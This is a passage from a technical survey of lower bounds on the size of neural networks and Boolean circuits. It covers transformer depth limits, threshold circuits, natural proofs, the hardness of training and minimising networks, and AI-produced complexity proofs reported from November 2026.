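Later work has mostly extended the result to other architectures and tasks. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers models that add linear attention layers, a variant that needs less compute and summarises the earlier text in running totals. Composing L functions is still impossible with L − 1 full attention layers, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each (4,096 for L = 2). Here too the bound on Hdb is a tiny power of n. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the players'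 game to bound the width of transformers on a related indexing task that quantum circuits can do.

Much stronger numbers are available when the messages have a fixed length. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, which read a text from left to right and carry forward a state of fixed size. If such a model has L layers and must compose K ≥ L + 3 functions on N values (with K − L odd), each message needs

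$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{(L+1)K^2}\right)$$

bits, even if the model may be wrong a third of the time. For two layers, five functions and a million values, that is about 13,000 bits with the constant set to 1. The same bound does not carry over to transformers, where the amount a stretch of text can receive grows with its length.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model can write intermediate results into its text before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. It can then read these results as it produces later tokens. For the chain of lookups, the model finds $i_1$, writes it down, uses it to look up $i_2$, and so on. Chen and colleagues point out that, with about L written steps, one layer with Hdb of order a power of log n is enough for any fixed L. Without writing, a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n. The written steps replace the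 missing layers, and the model uses the same parameters at every step.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), a model needs to write κ tokens to follow κ pointers through a list, however long the list is. For composition repeated many times, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt N$ written tokens, where N is the size of the problem. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 tokens for N = 1,000,000.

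*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies models in which each head copies the value of one token instead of averaging. If such a model writes far fewer tokens than it reads, fixing some of the input can make its answer independent of the rest. Parity depends on every bit left free, so the number of reasoning tokens must grow in proportion to the input length. The restriction to copying is essential, since two layers of ordinary attention can compute parity without writing any reasoning tokens.

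*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that adding filler tokens, which carry no content, before the answer enlarges the set of functions that fixed-depth transformers can compute. The filler lets the model compute at more positions in parallel without adding parameters.

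## Why strong bounds for a particular function are hard to prove

Almost every yes/no function of 100 bits needs a circuit of about $2^{100}/100$ two-input gates, which is more than $10^{28}$. Until November 2026, the best lower bound proved for an explicitly defined function was about 350 gates.

That figure had grown slowly. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates in 1984, and it took more than 30 years to raise the 3 to 3 + 1/86. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, reached 3.1n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam reached 3.5n. Li and Yang point out that nobody could prove even a 10n bound for a function in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Most of these proofs fix the input bits one at a time and show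 that each step removes a few gates. The constant is small because fixing one bit affects only the gates near it.

Neurons can read any number of inputs, so bounds for two-input gates do not apply to them directly. Researchers measure the size of a threshold network by counting either its neurons ("gates") or its connections ("wires"). The number of connections is closer to the number of parameters, because it equals the number of nonzero weights.

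### One hidden layer

The Kane and Williams bound from the previous section is for Andreev's function, which looks up a bit in a table of n/2 bits, using about log n block parities as the address. A computer can evaluate this function in linear time.

Suppose a threshold network with one hidden layer computes this function. We write the hardest function of $k = \log_2(n/2)$ bits into the table, leave one randomly chosen bit free in each address block, and fix the other address bits at random. The free bits can still produce every address, so the remaining network must compute the hardest function of $k$ bits. Networks with $s$ neurons on $k$ inputs can compute at most about $2^{k^2s}$ of the $2^{2^k}$ functions of $k$ bits, so the remaining network needs on the order of $2^k/k^2$ neurons, or $n/\log^2 n$.

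But few neurons still matter once most of the inputs are fixed. A neuron can still change its output only if the fixed part of its weighted sum lands so close to the threshold that the free inputs can tip it. By a lemma of Littlewood and Offord, a sum of n random terms, none of them tiny, lands in a given short interval with probability at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. With log n free inputs, a share of only about $\log n/\sqrt n$ of the neurons survives. The original network must therefore have had at least about $\sqrt n/\log n$ times as many neurons as the survivors, which gives

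$$\frac{n}{\log^2 n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n} = \frac{n^{3/2}}{\log^3 n}.$$

A similar argument gives a lower bound of order $n^{5/2}/\log^{7/2} n$ on the number of connections. Both bounds hold even if the network is right only slightly more often than a coin toss. With the constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound on neurons exceeds the input length $n$ only when $n$ is more than about 600 million. A network with one hidden layer can compute Andreev's function with order $n^3/\log n$ neurons, and a network with two hidden layers can do so with order $n$, so the function is hard only for very shallow networks.

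Larger bounds exist for less explicit functions. In 2016, Suguru Tamaki and, independently, Josh Alman, Timothy Chan and Ryan Williams raised the lower bound on the number of neurons to $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any ε > 0. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised it to $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$. Its function belongs to the class E^NP, which contains the functions a computer can evaluate in time exponential in n if it gets immediate answers to questions in NP. Such a function can be defined, but evaluating it on 100 bits may take roughly $2^{100}$ steps.

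These proofs use a method that Williams introduced around 2010. It needs an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates the share of the $2^n$ inputs on which the network outputs 1. The algorithm only has to be slightly faster than trying every input. If every function in E^NP had small networks, a small network could encode the record of a very long computation, and the algorithm could check that record in less time than the computation takes. This would contradict the time hierarchy theorem, by which some problems solvable within a given time cannot be solved much faster.

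The earlier algorithms replace the output neuron with a polynomial whose degree is about the square root of the number of hidden neurons. They work only while that degree is below $n$, which limits them to fewer than $n^2$ neurons. Chen and colleagues first fix most of the inputs, as Kane and Williams do. This leaves the outputs of only about one in $\sqrt n$ hidden neurons undecided, so a network with $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ neurons shrinks to fewer than $n^2$. Each way of fixing the inputs leaves a different network, and their main new step is showing that a short list of polynomials covers all of these networks.

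Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, proved a bound of order $n^3/\log^{12} n$ connections, also for a function in E^NP. A network with G hidden neurons has at least G connections and at most about nG, so Nag's bound implies only about $n^2$ neurons, and the bound of Chen and colleagues implies only about $n^{2.5}$ connections. Because of its logarithmic factor, Nag's bound, with all constants set to 1, exceeds that of Kane and Williams only when n is above $2^{117}$.

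| Hidden layers | Function | Neurons, at least | Connections, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kane and Williams) | Andreev's, linear time | $n^{1.5}/\log^3 n$ | $n^{2.5}/\log^{3.5} n$ |
| 1 (Chen and colleagues) | one in E^NP | $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ | the same |
| 1 (Nag) | one in E^NP | about $n^2$ | $n^3/\log^{12} n$ |
| 2, with a majority vote as output (Kane and Williams) | a variant of Andreev's, polynomial time | $n^{1.5}/\log^3 n$ | $n^{2.5}/\log^{3.5} n$ |

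All of these bounds are polynomial in n. Exponential bounds for one hidden layer have been proved only when the weights in one of the two layers are small, as in the majority-vote result for the inner product.

### Two hidden layers

Nobody has proved a superpolynomial bound, meaning one that exceeds every fixed power of n, for an explicit function with two hidden layers. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, this holds even when all the weights are small whole numbers, and the bound of Kane and Williams in the last row of the table is still the best. Their function for this case applies an error-correcting code to its lookup table before the lookup. The sigmoid paper extends the bound to sigmoid networks with two hidden layers, provided that the weights grow at most polynomially and the output separates "yes" from "no" by a clear margin.

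Networks whose neurons compute only AND and OR are much easier to analyse. A single 0 among its inputs forces an AND to output 0, so fixing a few inputs at random determines the outputs of most of the neurons. This is harder with threshold neurons, because a single input may not determine a neuron's output. Mathematicians proved exponential bounds for AND/OR networks of every fixed depth in the 1980s. For two hidden layers, the best bound for an explicit function stayed at about $2^{\sqrt n}$ for four decades. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that a 2026 paper by OpenAI improved on it.

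The same difficulty applies to ReLU networks. For yes/no functions of bits, a fixed-depth threshold network can compute whatever a fixed-depth ReLU network computes, using only polynomially more neurons, and two steep ReLU neurons can replace one threshold neuron. A superpolynomial bound at every fixed depth for either kind of network would therefore imply one for the other.

### Natural proofs

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s why the usual methods fail for stronger networks. A typical proof finds a property that the target function has and that no function with a small network has. In the majority-vote result, the property is that every large rectangle in the function's table contains nearly as many 0s as 1s. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if its property also meets two conditions:

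- It is constructive, which means that an algorithm can check it from the function's full table in time polynomial in the length of the table.
- It is large, which means that a randomly chosen function has it with a probability that is not too small, at least about one in a fixed power of the table's length.

The rectangle property meets both conditions. Computing the table's largest singular value, a standard matrix operation, is enough to confirm that the rectangles are balanced, and nearly every random table passes this test.

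A natural proof also provides a method for breaking codes. Cryptographers use families of pseudorandom functions, in which a secret key selects the function. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key no feasible test should distinguish it from a function whose output on each input is set by a coin toss.

Suppose small networks of some kind can compute a pseudorandom function family, and somebody has a natural proof of a superpolynomial lower bound against networks of that kind. We can then test an unknown function by listing its values on all inputs of, say, 20 bits, in a table of 1,048,576 entries, and checking whether the table has the property used in the proof. A random function passes reasonably often, but a pseudorandom function never does, because a small network computes it. If the number of steps in the check is the square of the table's length, the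 whole test takes about $10^{12}$ steps, or minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas a good key should withstand something like $2^{100}$ steps. The test works even if the key is much longer than 20 bits.

The barrier therefore applies to every kind of network that can compute pseudorandom functions. Safran notes that threshold networks of polynomial size with three hidden layers can compute candidate pseudorandom functions. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial bound for threshold networks with three or more hidden layers. Superpolynomial bounds are also missing for networks with one or two hidden layers, but the barrier does not explain why.

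The barrier depends on the unproved assumption that some pseudorandom function is secure. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) derives a natural-proofs barrier without such an assumption. The switching lemma is the standard tool for proving bounds on AND/OR networks.

A proof can avoid the barrier by failing one of its conditions. Counting arguments are large but apparently not constructive, because checking that a table has no small network seems to require searching through the networks, as the next section discusses. They also do not produce an explicit function. Diagonalization builds a particular function to differ from every small network somewhere, and random functions need not share the property that defines it. Williams's method relies on diagonalization through the time hierarchy theorem, so the barrier does not stop it in principle. To prove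 stronger bounds, it needs algorithms that can analyse larger and deeper networks than current ones can.

### Why a slightly larger bound would be enough

Eric Allender and Michal Koucký found in 2010 that, for some functions, a lower bound slightly above linear would already imply a superpolynomial one. Kane and Williams state this for neurons, where a bound above $n^{1.1}$ would be enough.

Consider the following task. The input is a list of n rearrangements of five objects, and the network must output the result of applying them all in order. Suppose that for every m, a threshold network with D layers and at most $m^{11}$ neurons can do this for m rearrangements. To handle n of them, cut the list into blocks of length $m = n^{1/100}$ and use one small network per block. That takes

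$$\frac nm\cdot m^{11} = n\,m^{10} = n^{1.1}$$

neurons, and each block now amounts to a single rearrangement. The list is m times shorter, so repeating the step costs much less. After 100 rounds one rearrangement is left, and the whole network has 100D layers and fewer than $2n^{1.1}$ neurons.

The same argument works for any power in place of 11, if the blocks are short enough. So if the task needed more than $2n^{1.1}$ neurons at every fixed depth, it would need more than any power of n at every fixed depth. That would solve one of the main open problems about threshold circuits, by showing that those of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot compute everything that logical formulas of polynomial size can.

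The existing bounds are slightly too weak for this argument. The best bounds on neurons that hold at every depth, such as the one for the inner product, are of order n. For connections, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a network with L hidden layers needs $n^{1+c^{-(L+1)}}$ connections to compute parity, for a fixed c > 1. Parity is a special case of the task, since a 1 can stand for swapping two objects and a 0 for leaving them alone. But the part of the exponent above 1 shrinks exponentially as L grows, and the argument requires it to stay fixed. Kane and Williams's exponent of 1.5 does not help either, because it holds only for one or two hidden layers, and the small networks in the argument end up 100 times as deep.

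In Safran's bound for the maximum in ReLU networks, the exponent also exceeds 1 by an amount that halves with each added layer. Safran notes that this bound is larger than any known for threshold circuits, but does not know of a reduction that would transfer it to them.

### From ReLU networks to threshold circuits

Strong bounds for real-valued functions are harder to prove because, under mild conditions, they imply bounds for threshold circuits, as Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2020. Suppose that a ReLU network of polynomial size and some fixed depth computes a function f, and that networks with L hidden layers, where L is at least 3, need exponential size to approximate f. Then some threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth have no equivalent of polynomial size with L − 2 hidden layers.

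Vardi and Shamir argue by contradiction. They first show that a somewhat deeper network with weights of polynomial size approximates the same function as the deep network, so huge weights are unnecessary. One can then round each input to a polynomially fine grid, write it in binary, and compute the digits of f with a threshold circuit of fixed depth.

Now suppose that every such circuit had an equivalent with L − 2 hidden layers. A ReLU network could compute the binary digits of each real input in one hidden layer, since a digit is a sum of steps and two ReLU neurons make a steep step. It could then simulate the circuit in L − 1 more hidden layers, the last of which computes the circuit's outputs, and combine these digits into the value of f in its output layer. This network would have L hidden layers and polynomial size, which contradicts the assumption about f.

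The conditions ensure that the conversion to digits works. The values of f must be at most polynomially large, and nearly all inputs must lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, because one layer of polynomial width can make only polynomially many steps. The input distribution must also not concentrate near the jumps between grid values, where a ReLU step returns a value between 0 and 1.

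Safran sets out what a separation between L hidden layers and some larger fixed number would then imply:

| Hidden layers in the shallower ReLU network | Consequence for threshold circuits |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none from this reduction |
| 3 | a superpolynomial bound for one hidden layer with arbitrary weights |
| 4 | a superpolynomial bound for two hidden layers |
| 5 or more | a superpolynomial bound that natural proofs cannot reach, if the candidate functions are secure |

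Safran's own hierarchy gives such separations for every L, but it does not have these consequences because all its inputs are exponentially far from the origin. A grid fine enough for the target function would need exponentially many steps, and rescaling the inputs does not change that number. The construction satisfies all the other conditions, so reducing the distance to a polynomial, with the slope and the error unchanged, would also solve the problems in the table.

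Telgarsky's sawtooth similarly avoids this barrier because its slope is steep and the network's depth grows. It is still unknown whether the corresponding result holds for threshold circuits, that is, whether polynomial-size circuits can compute more with polynomial depth than with fixed depth. The reduction also does not cover exact computation, so Safran's exponential bound for two hidden layers on the ordinary cube has no consequences for circuits.

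### The results of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI systems proved lower bounds that complexity theorists had sought for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the permanent is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. Circuits of polynomial size that add and multiply can compute the determinant but, according to the conjecture, not the permanent.

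According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix need $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ gates, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$. The best known circuits have about $2^n$ gates. Both proofs have computer-checked versions in Lean. They use diagonalization, which Aaronson expects is how they get around the natural proofs barrier. Before them, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent larger than order $n^2\log n$, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

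The new bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, but only at very large n. With the constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound equals $n^{(\ln n)^{1/3}}$, and the exponent reaches 3 only when n is about $5\times10^{11}$.

The theorem applies directly to networks in which each neuron outputs the square of its weighted sum. Such a network with W parameters is an algebraic circuit with order W gates, so these networks need superpolynomially many parameters to compute the permanent exactly for all real matrices. The theorem gives no bound for ReLU networks. ReLU networks of any size cannot compute the permanent exactly for all real matrices, because it is not piecewise linear, and the theorem does not cover approximation or matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1.

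A day later OpenAI released a paper that determines the exponent of matrix multiplication. One section contains the first superlinear lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits for an explicit function, element distinctness, which asks whether all the words in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians pointed out the lower bound after the paper was published.

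OpenAI's Lean proof covers tensor networks, in which each junction joins three wires and holds a small table of numbers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a Lean proof that any circuit of s two-input gates on n bits becomes a tensor network with at most n + 3s + 2 junctions. For a list of $2^w$ words of 2w bits each, which makes $n = 2w\cdot2^w$ bits, the number of gates must therefore exceed

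$$\frac{n\,(w^{\eta}-3)}{4}$$

for some η > 0 and all sufficiently large w. Since w is roughly log n, this is of order $n(\log n)^\eta$.

The proof shows that η exists but gives no value for it. It can't be above 1, because a circuit can sort the list with order $n\log n$ gates and then compare neighbours. If η were 0.1, the bound would exceed the earlier 3.5n only when w was above $17^{10}$, or about $2\times10^{12}$, and the list had $2^w$ words.

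### What the circuit bound means for networks

To apply the bound to a threshold network, we have to build the network out of two-input gates. Each neuron adds up those of its weights whose inputs are 1. Adding the weights in pairs takes five gates per binary digit, and the total is about 5(b + 1) gates per parameter, or 85 at 16 bits. A threshold network with W parameters of b bits that decides element distinctness therefore needs

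$$W \ge \frac{n\,(w^{\eta}-3)}{20\,(b+1)},$$

apart from small corrections.

For fixed b this is of order $n(\log n)^\eta$. It is the first superlinear bound on parameters for an explicit function that holds for networks of any depth. Proving such a bound is at least as hard as proving one for circuits, because a few threshold neurons with small weights can compute any two-input gate. At fixed precision, the smallest network of any depth and the smallest Boolean circuit for a function therefore differ in size by at most a constant factor.

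The new bound adds nothing at any realistic size. The answer depends on every bit of the list, so W must be at least n even without the new bound. At 16 bits, the new bound exceeds n only when $w^\eta$ is above 343. Even if η were 1, the list would need more than $2^{343}$ words, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The advantage also disappears if the precision grows with the input. Theoretical work on transformers often allows order $\log n$ bits per number, and dividing by a factor of that order cancels the $(\log n)^\eta$. The loss is larger for ReLU networks, because multiplying a $b$-bit weight by a $b$-bit output takes order $b^2$ gates by the usual method, and the simulation must also round the neurons' outputs. If the weights have unlimited precision, no bound follows.

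The bound barely constrains the number of parameters in a transformer. A transformer reuses its parameters at every token, so the circuit that imitates it grows with the length of the text as well as with W. A list of n bits takes up a number of tokens proportional to n, so this reuse alone gives the circuit on the order of n gates per parameter. The bound on the number of neurons is equally weak, because a single neuron can have n connections.

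With a superpolynomial bound for Boolean circuits, the extra gates needed to simulate weights would no longer matter. If some function in NP needed circuits of superpolynomial size, every network for it, of any depth, would need superpolynomially many parameters, as long as their precision grew at most polynomially. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some problems in NP have no single fast algorithm for inputs of every length. A different network can be used for each length, and its weights can hold information that no fast algorithm could find. A proof that P = NP would give a polynomial upper bound on network size for every function in NP.

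In late November 2026 there was no public proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. Aaronson raised his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) described talk of unpublished results that AI laboratories consider too dangerous to release.

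## Why the smallest network is hard to compute

For one fixed task, someone could try to find the smallest network by computer instead of relying on theorems. The program would check whether any network with s neurons can perform the task, starting from s = 1 and increasing s until one can. The difficulty of this search depends on how the task is specified in the program's input.

The task may be given as a dataset, a complete table of values, or a trained network. Given a dataset, the network has to be right only on the listed inputs. Given a trained network, the smaller network must compute the same function. A program can check a proposed network against a dataset or table by running it on every row. A trained network with 100 input bits may have only a few thousand parameters, but its table of values has $2^{100}$ rows, so even checking that two networks agree can be infeasible.

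### Fitting a dataset with three neurons

Checking whether a single threshold neuron can fit the data is easy. Each data point gives one linear inequality in the weights, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that linear programming can find weights satisfying all of them in polynomial time, if any exist.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that the problem becomes NP-complete for a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one output neuron. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore imply that P = NP.

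These proofs usually start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or not-y or z". Blum and Rivest started from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether some elements can be divided into two groups so that none of the given sets lies entirely in one group. *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (2017) includes the standard translation from 3-SAT to set splitting. The elements are the variables, their negations and one extra element F. Each variable gives the set {x, not-x}, and each clause gives the set containing its three terms and F. Given a valid split, the terms in the group without F are set to true. Every clause then has at least one true term, because otherwise its set would lie entirely in F's group.

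A set splitting problem can be turned into a dataset whose inputs have one coordinate per element. The all-zero input gets label 1, and each input with a single 1 gets label 0. Each set becomes an input with 1s at its members and 0s elsewhere, and gets label 1.

Suppose for now that the output neuron computes the AND of the two hidden neurons. Every element's point has label 0, so at least one hidden neuron outputs 0 on it. Put the element in group 1 if the first neuron does, and in group 2 otherwise. Could a set with k members lie entirely in group 1? The first neuron outputs 1 on the all-zero input, so its bias b is positive. It outputs 0 on each member, so $w_i + b \le 0$ for each of them. On the set's own point its weighted sum is then

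$$w_1 + \dots + w_k + b \;\le\; -kb + b,$$

which is negative for $k \ge 2$. The neuron outputs 0 on a point with label 1, so the network does not fit. The same holds for group 2, so any network that fits the data gives a valid splitting. In the other direction, a splitting gives the weights. The first neuron has bias ½, weight −1 on the members of group 1 and a large positive weight on everything else, and the second neuron does the same for group 2.

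Adding three inputs and six points forces the output neuron to act as an AND. On the new inputs, 000, 101 and 011 have label 1, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 have label 0. Any two points with label 1 have the same sum as two points with label 0 (for example, 101 + 011 = 001 + 111), so a half-space that contains two points with label 1 must also contain a point with label 0. If the output neuron computed an OR, two half-spaces would have to cover all three points with label 1 and contain no point with label 0. This is impossible, because one of the half-spaces would contain two of the three points.

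A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a dataset of 708 points with 204 inputs each. A network with two hidden neurons can fit this dataset if and only if the formula has a solution.

This proof works only if the number of inputs can grow. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that ReLU networks are hard to train even on data in a plane, if the number of neurons can grow. To fit their data points, the network's output must form raised strips across the plane. For each clause there are three possible slopes, which indicate the true term, and for each variable there are two, which indicate true or false.

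Limiting the precision of the weights made the counting bounds possible, but it can make finding the weights harder. According to *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (2024), training is NP-hard for a single neuron without a nonlinearity if its weights must come from a discrete set. The proof uses exact cover, the problem of choosing K of some given sets so that every element lies in exactly one chosen set. The neuron has one input per set, and a weight of 1 means that the set is chosen. Each element becomes a data point with label 1, whose inputs are 1 for the sets that contain the element and 0 for the others. One more point has all inputs 1 and label K. With arbitrary real weights, fitting the same data means solving a system of linear equations, which can be done with school algebra.

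### Weights with no short description

Blum and Rivest's problem is in NP because threshold neurons never need long weights, so a program can write down a good set of weights and check it. ReLU networks differ. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output h, the condition h = max(0, z) is the same as

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

Deciding whether a network can fit a dataset therefore means deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This general problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and the class ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be translated into it in polynomial time. A problem in ∃ℝ is ∃ℝ-complete if the existential theory of the reals can also be translated into it in polynomial time.

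Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that training is ∃ℝ-complete, even without nonlinear activations. Their proof used networks with unusual wiring, and the same datasets would be easy for fully connected networks. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) proved the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

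Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and most researchers believe that ∃ℝ contains more. If so, according to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, no polynomial-time translation turns every training problem into one that 3-SAT or integer programming solvers can handle. The difficulty is writing down a solution. The equation $x^2 = 2$ has no rational solution, and thirty equations of the form $x_{k+1} = x_k^2$, starting from $x_0 = 2$, force a number with more than a billion binary digits.

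Until 2026 the best general upper bound on ∃ℝ was PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) presents a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. The first level of the hierarchy includes questions such as whether more than half of all n-bit strings pass a quick test. At each further level, the test can use answers to questions from the level below. Meiburg's proof puts ∃ℝ on the fourth level, and a similar proof that OpenAI released a week later puts it on the 26th. Meiburg's proof works by computing individual digits of exponentially long numbers without writing the numbers out.

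The new bound does not make training any faster in practice. The first level of the hierarchy already includes all of NP.

### Shrinking a table of values

The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates computes a given truth table of $N = 2^n$ bits. It is in NP, since a program can check a proposed circuit by running it on all N rows. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman write in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that whether MCSP is NP-complete has been an open question for nearly fifty years.

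A fast algorithm for finding the smallest network is unlikely. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, note that such an algorithm would rule out pseudorandom functions, by the same test that gives rise to the natural proofs barrier. They also explain why it is difficult to prove that the problem is NP-hard. A translation from 3-SAT would have to turn every formula without a solution into a table that no small circuit computes. It would therefore produce provably hard functions, which the previous section showed to be difficult. Murray and Williams proved that an ordinary translation would separate EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, from ZPP, those that a randomised algorithm solves quickly without ever making an error. Researchers generally believe that these classes differ, but a proof seems far beyond current techniques.

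The best evidence for NP-completeness comes from Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, which proves hardness for a variant where the circuits may also use a random function.

Shuichi Hirahara proved, using a randomised translation, that the problem becomes NP-hard if some entries of the table are blank and the circuit may output anything there. A table with blanks is a dataset written out at the length of the full table. The blanks seem to matter a great deal. Carmosino and colleagues explain that Hirahara's kind of translation cannot work for complete tables unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a finite height. This hierarchy is a tower of complexity classes above NP that most researchers believe to be infinite.

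These results concern circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eric Allender's survey *The New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* points out that nobody has found a way to translate between versions of the problem that use different gates, including threshold gates. Finding the smallest threshold network could be much easier or harder than finding the smallest circuit, though this is unlikely.

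### Shrinking a trained network

Two different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes nothing. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), neither does reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron, along with its bias. A network with 100 hidden tanh neurons therefore has about $10^{188}$ equivalent settings, all of the same size. (In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.)

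For a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh neurons,

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i),$$

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 exactly when a smaller equivalent exists. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, lists the four conditions, of which at least one must hold:

- Some $a_i$ is 0, so the neuron has no effect on the output.
- Some $b_i$ is 0, so the neuron only adds a constant.
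- Two neurons have the same $b$ and $c$.
- Two neurons have the same $b$ and $c$ with opposite signs.

Farrugia-Roberts turns these conditions into a procedure that always reaches the smallest network. It works on this one, for example:

$$f(x) = 1 + 2\tanh(3x+1) + 0.5\tanh(-3x-1) + 4\tanh(0.5).$$

First, it removes neurons with b = 0 and adds their constants to d. The third neuron contributes 4 tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.848, so d becomes 2.848. Next, it merges neurons whose b and c agree up to sign. The second neuron equals −0.5 tanh(3x + 1), so the first two become 1.5 tanh(3x + 1). Finally, it removes any neuron whose combined outgoing weight is 0. What remains is

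$$f(x) = 2.848 + 1.5\tanh(3x+1),$$

with one neuron and 4 parameters instead of three neurons and 10. The check for zero has to come last because merging can produce new zeros. If the second neuron's outgoing weight had been 2, the first two would have cancelled and the function would have been a constant.

Letting the input x be complex shows why no smaller network exists. Since tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2, each neuron tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at a point with real part −c/b and imaginary part π/(2|b|). This point is closest to the real line for the neuron with the largest |b|. Any other neuron with the same |b| has a point with a different real part, so nothing cancels the infinity, and every network that computes the same function must contain that neuron. Subtracting it and repeating the argument shows that the other neurons are also required.

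The procedure takes little more time than sorting the neurons. It gives the exact minimum for a particular function, but only among networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The other methods in these sections almost never give an exact minimum.

### Neurons that are nearly redundant

Training almost never produces weights that satisfy Sussmann's conditions exactly. Farrugia-Roberts therefore asks whether changing each parameter by at most ε can give a network that reduces to r neurons or fewer, and proves that this problem is NP-complete.

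A neuron with input weight b and bias c can be treated as a point (b, c) in the plane. A group of neurons can merge if their points fit in a square with sides 2ε, because the points can then all move to the same place. If every b and every outgoing weight is larger than ε, merging is the only way to remove a neuron. Finding the smallest nearby network then amounts to covering the points with as few squares as possible, a well-known NP-complete problem. The problem is hard even for networks with a single input.

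Farrugia-Roberts also gives a fast greedy method. It goes through the neurons in order and adds each one to an existing group if it lies within ε of the group's first member. Take three neurons with the same c and outgoing weight 1, with b = 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and let ε be 0.1. The second joins the first, but the third is too far from the first and starts its own group, so the method returns two neurons. Moving all three to b = 1.1 would leave one. The greedy method can return too many neurons but never too few.

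The definition also covers only networks whose weights are close to the original ones. A much smaller network with completely different weights might compute nearly the same function.

With more layers, the problem is hard even without the restriction to nearby weights. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) covers the problem of finding the fewest neurons in two hidden layers that approximate a given ReLU network to a given average accuracy over the whole input space. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a target network. If the formula has no solution, the constant 0 is close enough to the target and no neurons are needed. Otherwise, at least d + 2 neurons are needed, where d is the number of inputs and can be as small as 1. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a network within even a thousand times the minimum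 size, because it would have to return zero neurons whenever zero is enough.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

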